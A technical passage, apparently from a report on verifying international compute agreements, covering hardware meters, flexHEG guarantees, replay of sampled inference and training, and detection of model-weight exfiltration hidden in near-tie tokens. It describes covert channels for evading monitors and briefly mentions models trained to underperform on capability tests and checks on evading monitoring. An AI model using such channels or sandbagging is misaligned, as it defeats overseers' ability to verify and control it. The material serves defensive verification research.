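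Power use is harder to falsify without physical changes. *Emission Impossible* (2025), a paper on carbon accounting, proposes signed readings from electricity meters. The proposal still depends on nobody having bypassed the meter, but the electricity supplier has a reason to check because it bills from the same readings.

However, power draw doesn't directly show how many operations a chip has performed. In the threat model of *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the host controls number formats, clock speeds and idle states. Nvidia's H100 has twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so similar power readings could correspond to quite different operation counts. Power readings are therefore better for detecting a large omission, such as a hall of supposedly idle chips drawing full power, than for confirming an exact total.

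A more direct fix is to put the meter where work can't bypass it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests placing the guarantee processor on a data path that the accelerator needs in order to run. The host would then have to alter the hardware to hide work, and inspectors could look for the alterations.

### Leaks outside the report

**Refusals.** A rigged meter can leak information by failing at a chosen moment. Dauterman and colleagues calculate that a token that may fail once in T uses can leak about log2(T + 1) bits, or about 13 bits for hourly reports over a year. They argue that this hardly helps an attacker steal a cryptographic key, because it raises the chance of success by a factor of at most T + 1. But 13 bits would have been more than enough to identify a silo, and a single bit could reveal whether a cluster had started a training run.

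A large fleet makes this worse. If 100 rigged meters out of 10,000 failed in a year, their failure times could encode about 1,300 bits in total. The host could cut the leak to under 4 bits per meter by reporting failures only at the end of each month. But the verifier might then not learn for up to a month that a meter had stopped, and the host could cheat during that time.

The same rule also lets a dishonest host block an accurate report and blame the meter. An invalid signature doesn't prove that the meter is at fault, since the host could have made it up. If the signature is valid but the host says the count is wrong, the verifier can't judge the dispute without seeing the inputs. Dauterman and colleagues leave open how a browser could prove to a third party that a token had misbehaved. The parties to a compute agreement would need a procedure for examining the meter together.

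**Timing.** A token can also encode information in how long it takes to answer. True2F could release every answer a fixed time after the request, say five seconds, but users would notice the wait. A fixed delay is much easier for a meter, because nobody is waiting for its report. If the host requests the report at five minutes to the hour and forwards it on the hour, delays of less than five minutes reveal nothing. A longer delay counts as a refusal.

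The host checks only what leaves the meter through the agreed connection. A rigged meter could store secrets for years and release them to someone who took it away and entered the right password. True2F doesn't protect against this. The host should therefore never hand over a used meter, but the verifier may want to dismantle it to look for tampering. As a compromise, both sides could examine used meters together inside the host's building and destroy the parts there. A meter could also contain a radio transmitter or send signals through its power supply, so the host has to inspect and shield it even if every report is correct.

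## Counting compute on or beside the chip

A host can check every byte of a meter's report and still pass on a count that is too low. How much an undercount matters depends on what the count is used for. Several laws now impose duties based on the number of operations, and some treaty proposals would set limits based on it.

The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations is general-purpose, and that one trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office after reaching the higher threshold (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose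 AI models*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies above 10^26 operations. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. It has been in force since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

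In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple propose that states agree on limits to the compute used to train a model. A state could show that a model was trained with less compute than the limit, without revealing the exact amount. It could also show that no model above the limit was ever trained on a particular set of chips.

### Anthropic's figures and the outside estimates

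On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its base models predict text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

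A reply to that post, from the commenter Vladimir_Nesov, shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations, or the work of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips. Nesov now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, that it used less text per parameter, and that the chips run at about 40% of their peak speed. Nesov had previously used 60–70% when working out the models' size from the cost of running them.

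Outsiders can't directly observe any of these things, which is an argument for measuring compute. But the disclosure weakens the case for a 10^26 threshold, since most of a leading company's new models fall below it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

If the size of the model and the amount of training data are known, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it trains on). For each token, the chip multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

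A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This approximation leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the parameters used. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. If they recompute everything, the chips do about 8ND operations, or 8.4 × 10^24 in this example. A meter would include this repeated work, so an agreement has to state whether that work counts.

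The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. An H100's peak rate is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the 6.3 × 10^24 operations in about 18 days.

Suppose the host tells the verifier that it reached only 30% utilisation. The verifier then calculates 4.7 × 10^24 operations, which misses a quarter of the work. In general, the hidden share is 1 minus the ratio of claimed to real utilisation. Over a year, the same chips would do 1.26 × 10^26 operations, but the host could report 9.5 × 10^25, which is under a 10^26 limit. The hidden work would be enough for five more models like the one in the example.

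An inspector can count the chips and check how many days they ran, but utilisation depends on software that only the host sees. If the verifier assumed 100% utilisation to be safe, it would put the 18-day run at 1.6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place it above the EU's higher threshold. The peak rate is also uncertain because it depends on the number format.

The compute used in a training run depends on the chips' utilisation as well as their number and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 95 days of training would have used 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 2.6 × 10^25 at 40%.

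### Where to put the meter

A meter could sit in several places, and what it misses depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne compare most of these places in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

| Place | What it sees | What can mislead it | Can existing chips have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters, read by firmware on the accelerator | Operations, memory use and traffic inside the chip | Altered firmware, or software that resets the counters | Yes, if the vendor writes and signs an update |
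| Separate processor on the data path | Data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator | A bypass, or false figures from inside the accelerator | Usually only in a new design |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Work that stays within a server or rack, or faked memory reads | Yes, by replacing the card |
| Power and other analogue sensors | How busy the chip is, and sometimes the type of work | Changes of number format or clock speed, or a second power supply | Yes, from outside the chip |

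**Performance counters** are closest to the computation. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which can access everything on the chip. But the host may be able to load unsigned firmware by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. Some chips have defences against this, such as repeating the check.

**A processor on the data path** doesn't rely on the firmware, but it has to keep up with the accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with nearby GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take the equivalent of 11% of the GPU's computing power, compared with 3% for the traffic to nearby GPUs and 0.5% for the connection to the wider network. A processor placed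 further from the chip therefore needs much less computing power, but it observes less of the chip's activity.

**The network card** is their preferred place for a design by an outside group. It already handles traffic between servers, and data centres can buy it from a different manufacturer than the GPUs. It misses traffic that stays within a rack, but this matters less for very large training runs, which need more than one rack. At 40% utilisation, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs would do about 6 × 10^23 operations in three months, far below 10^25. A card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing blocks such reads, and a skilled attacker might fake the replies.

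**Power sensors** are the easiest to add. The plug-in module that manages a server is a less disruptive option than the network card. It already receives power readings and is simple to replace, but it is not on the data path, so the host could more easily feed it false readings.

### The flexHEG design

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple combine several of these ideas in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A guarantee processor measures what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. Petrie and Aarne keep these parts separate so that different parties can build them.

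**The guarantee processor** needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and the ability to sign reports, preferably with post-quantum signatures. Ideally it would also have enough computing power to redo the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's total, so that it could recheck small random parts of what the accelerator did. Sensitive data would stay on the device, and the owner would decide whether to show anyone the signed result.

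The design would be open. To further guard against backdoors, the device could contain guarantee processors from three manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result. Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and a hidden circuit is less useful to an attacker who can't predict where each function will go.

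**The secure enclosure** can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough if the aim is to detect cheating. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

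A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that monitor a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and it automatically erases the device's keys if the mesh is broken. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example by releasing stored charge into the chip. The sensors need a battery, since an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the device. A third kind of enclosure derives its secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so damaging the mesh also destroys the key. This works without a battery, but reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

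Cooling makes the enclosure harder to design, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape.

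An enclosure could hold one chip, a rack or even a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but breaking into one gives access to more chips, and something inside will need repair sooner. Spare accelerators could reduce the need for repairs. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they can't estimate what this would cost per device.

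**The interlock** is a guarantee processor, or a component it controls, that sits on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. It encrypts data leaving the enclosure. Before a job, the host declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the key only to the declared recipients, so the processors can determine which chips are working together. The rules could also require an outside authority to approve the connections first.

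Firmware updates need approval from several parties. The device installs an update once k of the n authorised parties have signed it, ignoring duplicate and unauthorised signatures. Small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones, and an update can change who signs the next one.

The host could refuse to install a stricter rule. This doesn't matter for verification, because the signed result would show that the device was running the old rules. To enforce a rule, the accelerator can require a new licence at regular intervals, for example every three months, and each licence can specify a minimum firmware version.

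### Adding up the work of many chips

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that exchange results. If each result carried a single running total of operations, chips could count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. B does 1,000 more and returns a result marked 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations.

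Their procedure therefore keeps a separate count for each chip:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Each interlock gives its accelerator a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. The interlock adds the accelerator's operations to the count as it works. When the accelerator sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data.
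4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If both logs contain a session, it keeps the higher count.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed copy of the log. The sum of the counts is the amount of work that could have contributed to that result.

In the example, B's log reads "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". When A receives it, A keeps its own 2,000 and adds B's 1,000, which gives the correct total. If A then does 500 more operations, its log reads "A: 2,500, B: 1,000". Chips in unrelated jobs never appear in A's log because none of their data reaches A. A log for a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips typically exchange.

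With a long message, an accelerator could keep working after the log has gone out and add the new results to the end of the message. The log can include an allowance for this, and the interlock stops the message if the accelerator exceeds it.

A host could also hide earlier work in data brought in from outside the cluster. It could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as ordinary training data. The interlock would therefore log a hash of everything that enters. An auditor could check that the data came from people, or the rules could require the data to be several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait between runs, a host would need more than two years to reach 10^27 this way.

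Step 3 of the procedure has a large gap because Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock already has a count of its own accelerator's work. They suggest taking this count from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or power readings. The log would combine the counts correctly but carry forward any error in them. In their stronger proposal, the host declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes random parts of the results. At about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte every second, so the devices would have to share the checking. This part still needs years of research.

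The log can also omit computation that influenced a model but whose output never reached it. If a cluster generates a thousand practice solutions and passes only the best one to the model, the compute used to generate the other 999 may not appear in the total.

### Cost, time and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan has four main projects:

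| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor: study existing network cards, then design an open one | 12–44 |
| Log each chip's operations and check the log | About 24 |
| Check the log automatically against the agreed rules | 14 or more |

Together these come to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The enclosure could be usable in one to three years. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne expected deployment of the whole system to take two to four years, which means 2027 to 2029, if it proved easy to integrate. Their goal, however, was to be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

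Building the meter into the accelerator itself would take longer. The estimate is one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development.

The prototype covers only a small part of the design. It measures a chip's power use at high resolution from outside the chip.

The proposed limit on the extra cost is roughly 1–2% in ordinary use ($300 to $600 on a $30,000 H100), or 5% ($1,500) where regulation requires the system. This is a target, and nobody has yet built a full system that could test it.

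### Objections and the designers' replies

A processor that can read an accelerator's memory and switch it off would be an attractive target, and one flaw could expose every data centre that uses the design. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the processor small and open, so that outsiders can look for flaws, and letting only a signed result leave the device. These measures are reasonable for a processor that only reports. Enforcement carries more risk, because an attacker could use it to shut down the accelerator. Adding processors from several manufacturers doesn't fully remove this risk because, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, a single compromised one might be enough for sabotage.

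Whoever controls the updates and licences could also abuse them, by imposing harsh limits on a rival or by withholding licences until its chips stop. The k-of-n rule is meant to prevent this, but the choice of k involves a trade-off. Suppose five states share control. If approval takes three, three allies can impose new rules on the other two. If it takes four, any two states can block an urgent security fix or let every licence expire.

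Petrie and Aarne propose a minimum mode that nobody can revoke, in which the chips keep running at reduced speed. That speed must be low enough for the rules to have force but high enough to give users meaningful protection. Repairing a security flaw in that mode would also require the users' cooperation. States that want only verification can avoid most of these problems by leaving out enforcement.

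The threshold itself may become obsolete. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, ITHome reports. The investor David Sacks objects that a draft US bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

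The designers reply, in part, that updates can change the limit or replace it with a rule about what a model can do. But testing capabilities is also hard, because a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's proposal combines tests of the finished model with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to AI research. A compute meter could not perform any of these tests or checks.

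Falling compute requirements would also make secret projects easier. backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on watching large clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations to train with the newest methods.

Compliance with a lower compute threshold is harder to verify. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, while a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 for the same time. A host with 100,000 chips could do the smaller run on about 3% of them, so a small error in the meters' total could hide it.

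## Rerunning a sample of the declared work

A meter's total doesn't show what the chips were computing. To find out, a verifier can test the host's account of its work by repeating parts of it on another machine:

1. The host records the model, input, output, random seed and settings of every job, and sends the verifier a commitment to the whole record. Network taps that hash the traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, can tie this record to what really crossed the cables.
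2. The verifier picks entries at random.
3. The host opens those entries, and a second machine reruns the jobs.
4. The verifier compares the new results with the recorded ones.

The host must commit to its record before anyone can know which entries will be sampled. Lim and Yong (2026) used the same order for cryptographic proofs in *Seal, Then Sample*, and measured what happens if the sample depends only on a record the host wrote. The host can falsify entries, check whether the sample would include them, and change the record slightly and try again if it would. On GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If 1% of the entries were false and the sample contained 300, about one attempt in 20 would escape detection, so the host would need a quarter of a second on average.

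The verifier should accept exactly one record per period and only then draw the sample, using randomness that the host can't predict or control. A host that refuses to open an entry or asks to resubmit its record must not get a new draw.

### Why the same computation can give different results

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

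*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result. Adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 as 32-bit numbers, then rounding the total to 16 bits, gives 23.391 in one order and 23.375 in another.

A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads, and how it divides them determines the order of the additions, which can slightly change the rounded result. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

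Most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced it to conditions that a host can record:

| What to record | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Chip model | The circuits add numbers in groups of a fixed size and approximate some functions, such as exponentials |
| Exact model weights | The number format determines how much rounding occurs |
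| Parallel layout | Splitting a sum across several GPUs changes its order |
| Software versions and kernels (the small programs that run each operation on a GPU) | Each kernel divides sums in its own way |
| Batch size, the number of requests processed together | The software may choose a different kernel for a different batch size |

The exception is a kernel that uses atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order can change from run to run. Cankaya found this problem only in certain kernels for models compressed to integer formats, and switching one model to another kernel for the same format removed it.

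### Matching every bit

Cankaya tested inference, the running of a trained model, with unmodified open-source software on rented GPUs. When all five conditions were fixed and the software used no atomic additions, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same GPU type. In one test, seven GPU types each processed the same prompt ten times. Each type always reproduced its own result. The H100 and H200 also matched each other, but neither matched the A100.

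A verifier may not have the host's type of chip, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the program correctly predicted all 71 million A100 values that Cankaya checked for a 4,000-token input. It failed on an H100 with a 100-token input, where Nvidia's library switched to an undocumented kernel and 37.9% of the values in one step differed.

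This emulation is slow, but rerunning only a sample keeps the amount of computation manageable. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Three large server CPUs could do the arithmetic in a day, or about 30 if emulation makes it ten times slower. With the same slowdown, rerunning 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each in a day would take about 4,600 CPUs.

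An exact match can also help show that the host didn't add undeclared requests to a batch, because a larger batch often changes the rounding. An approximate comparison on another type of chip misses such additions. When Cankaya replayed A100 work on an H100, using the wrong method to compress the model to 4-bit integers produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those from changing chips. A wrong batch size produced differences about as large as those from changing chips, so it did not stand out.

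Even exact replay can't always reveal the batch size. Some batch sizes produce identical results, and DeepSeek has built kernels that give the same result for any batch size. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the property the verifier wants to check.

The emulator doesn't yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects them to involve no new kinds of arithmetic, and repeated GPU runs of several such models matched exactly.

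*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes replay simpler by fixing the conditions in advance. The service requires one GPU model per job, specific driver versions and its own kernels, which run at 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. In 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines, using a set of 1,000 prompts, every result matched, but results from an A100 never matched those from an H100.

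Anyone can challenge a result from the service within a set period. A committee then reruns the job, and the company that originally ran it loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the committee's votes confirm the result. The committee members decrypt the customer's data inside TEEs, so the physical attacks described earlier would threaten the data's privacy.

### Allowing small differences

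If the verifier can't reproduce the host's exact conditions, it has to decide which differences are harmless. DiFR does this by having the host and the verifier share a random seed. To choose the next token, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. With the same seed, the host and the verifier add the same numbers, so they should nearly always pick the same token. Karvonen and colleagues found that they did over 98% of the time.

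Where the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the host's token scored below the highest-scoring token. Rounding errors usually swap only tokens with nearly equal scores, so a wide gap is suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs. Because it already has the complete answer, it can process all the tokens in one pass, typically three to five times faster than generating them. Processing them together changes the order of the additions, so this method is unsuitable for exact replay.

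Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. They could identify a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's cached data on earlier text as 8-bit numbers, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was weaker when the honest runs came from a mix of GPUs. For one model, the average gap then no longer reliably revealed a 10% increase in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

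The host shouldn't choose the seed alone, because it could keep trying seeds until an honest answer happened to encode a message, as the rigged signing device described earlier could. Choosing the seed by a joint coin flip prevents this.

The tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who controls an AI company's server and hides a model's weights in that model's answers. In a compute agreement, a host could use the same method to send out the results of undeclared work.

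Their bound counts the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. A position where it would accept only one token can't carry a message, but a choice between two can carry one bit. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions, roughly what Rinberg and colleagues observed, a 500-token answer can hide about 10 bits.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, which is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text.

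Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

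Their own method accumulates evidence across responses and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, as long as traffic conditions don't change. It caught all of those attacks, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can confine the hidden bits to near-ties, which makes them harder to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 responses. That rate is very slow for stealing a model, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens.

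### Finding the first wrong step in a training run

A training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, each depending on the one before. Under an "optimistic" scheme, the client accepts the result unless someone challenges it, and the challenger must show where the training went wrong.

In the 2024 scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the training, and both sides save hashes of the model at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first interval in which the two runs diverged, and a judge then needs to examine only that interval.

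The trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra precision and round each intermediate result, so that honest runs match on different GPUs. Sometimes a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies that choice when necessary.

This produced identical models on three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The language model's rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. A dishonest trainer could also steer the result by choosing the roundings it records, though Srivastava and colleagues expect this to have little effect.

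Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce the judge's work to a single operation. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute:

1. Each trainer sends hashes of its model at, say, 20 points in the run. The referee finds the first point where they differ.
2. The trainers rerun only the interval before that point, saving hashes at 20 points within it. They repeat this until they reach a single step. A run of 160,000 steps takes four rounds (8,000, 400, 20 and 1).
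3. The trainers send hashes of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. If the trainers agree on the inputs to that operation but not on its output, the referee recomputes it.

The trainers repeat less than 6% of the run in total. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest, but will accept a wrong one if they are all dishonest.

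Verde works only if honest trainers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes every supported GPU add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. The library handles only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, whereas large training runs use thousands of GPUs and mostly shorter number formats.

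Similar schemes exist for inference. Arun and colleagues cite Agatha, a 2021 system that settles disputes over a neural network's output in much the same way, and EigenAI is a more recent example. For training, Cankaya notes that some common kernels still use atomic additions, but that deterministic alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them. RepOps leaves coordinating the order of additions across many GPUs to future work.

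In a compute agreement, a second full training run would usually cost too much. Instead, the host could commit to a series of saved models, and the verifier could rerun random stretches of training between them. This would probably catch a host that had misdescribed a large part of the run, but could easily miss one altered step.

### Replaying on a machine that the verifier doesn't trust

Exact replay works best on a copy of the host's own system, but the host could rig the copy to confirm false claims. To guard against this, Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes keeping the copy in a separate facility, cut off from the host. A tap on the copy's data connection passes it only the inputs of each job, never the output the host claimed, and then compares the copy's output with the claimed one.

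If the host hid 20 secret bits in an answer by choosing between near-ties, the copy would have about a one in a million chance of matching them, because it doesn't have those bits.

But the original and the copy could follow the same secret rule, such as replacing the declared model with one that needs less compute, and their outputs would still match. The host might also hide the claimed output in the inputs. Cankaya therefore adds a machine that the verifier controls. This machine may be of a different type, so it can compare outputs only approximately, but that is enough to catch a substituted model or an output that the declared model would hardly ever produce. Using both the copy and the verifier's machine limits the host's ability to cheat much more than using either alone.

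The arrangement works only if both sides trust the tap that fingerprints the original traffic and the tap at the replay facility does not leak the claimed output to the copy. The taps are much simpler than the GPUs. In Cankaya's wider system design, the comparison happens in an isolated facility, which also helps protect the host's models and data.

### When the results don't match

A failed comparison could mean that the host cheated, but there are innocent explanations. A chip may have made an error in the original run or in the replay. Alves and colleagues had mismatches during testing because of faulty memory, and fixed this by making sure error correction was on. The host may also have recorded the wrong batch size or software version.

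Even a low failure rate among honest jobs produces many false alarms. Suppose a verifier checks a million jobs a day and one honest job in 10,000 fails the check. That makes about 100 false alarms a day. If the host also falsifies one job in 100,000, the verifier will see about ten violations a day, so only about 9% of the alarms will be real.

The false-alarm rate would be far higher if the verifier treated every differing token as a failure. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one differing token in 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. At those rates, a million checks of honest responses would produce at least 410,000 false alarms.

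A single alarm therefore proves little, but the total can be strong evidence of cheating. In the first example, the verifier expects 3,000 alarms in a 30-day month and gets 3,300. If failures are independent, chance would typically move the total by about 55, so normal failures are very unlikely to explain an excess of 300. This calculation requires an accurate normal failure rate. If the host supplied that rate from its own tests, it could have inflated the rate to hide later cheating. Real faults also tend to cluster, for example on one bad chip, which makes large swings more common.

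*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the parties should test for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to escalate an investigation. The process should reliably end by attributing the mismatch to technical error or malice. They could, for instance, agree on these steps:

1. **Repeat the replay on another machine.** If the result now matches the host's, the first replay machine probably made the error.
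2. **Check the metadata.** The host may correct an entry once, using logs that it committed to before the sample was drawn. If it could try 16 batch sizes until one matched, it would gain up to four bits of freedom to hide a message.
3. **Check related jobs.** The verifier reruns other work from the same chip and the same period. A faulty chip may fail on many unrelated jobs, while a dishonest host may falsify one type of job on many chips.
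4. **Find the first difference.** The host reruns the job and discloses hashes of the intermediate results, so the parties can locate the error as in Verde. A single wrong bit suggests a hardware fault. Consistently coarser rounding suggests an undeclared number format.
5. **Inspect the chip.** Both sides test it where it is. If it repeats the error, the host takes it out of service.
6. **Decide the case.** An unexplained mismatch counts towards an agreed monthly limit, and exceeding the limit counts as a violation. So does missing a deadline or deleting the data needed for a replay.

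Each step reveals more of the host's information, so the parties should take the later steps only when the earlier ones fail to explain the mismatch. The limit in step 6 prevents one random memory error from causing a diplomatic crisis, but a careful host could cheat just below it. Some violations, such as leaking a key, may need only a few false records.

### Work outside the record

Replay can't detect a training run that the host never recorded, however many declared jobs the verifier checks.

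A match also doesn't show which chips did the work. A host could run its declared jobs on chips the verifier doesn't know about and use the declared chips for something else. Every replay would still match, because the declared results would be correct.

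## Getting correct results from untrusted chips by proof or redundancy

Replay takes the verifier about as much computing as the host used on the sampled job. Verifiable computation aims to make checking take much less computing than the job itself, so that the verifier can use a small trusted computer to check results from a large untrusted accelerator. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish) lists checking machines that someone could physically tamper with among the uses of verifiable computation.

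### Checking a matrix product

The tensor-core test described earlier checks matrix products with a shortcut that Freivalds found in the 1970s. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, A and B, and returns C. Each of the 10^8 entries in C takes 10,000 multiplications, so redoing the work takes 10^12. The verifier instead picks a random vector r of 10,000 numbers and computes:

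1. Br, which takes 10^8 multiplications
2. A(Br), which takes another 10^8
3. Cr, which takes another 10^8

If C = AB, then A(Br) = Cr. The test takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer than the product.

To see why a wrong product rarely passes, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. C passes only if Dr = 0, and for row i this means

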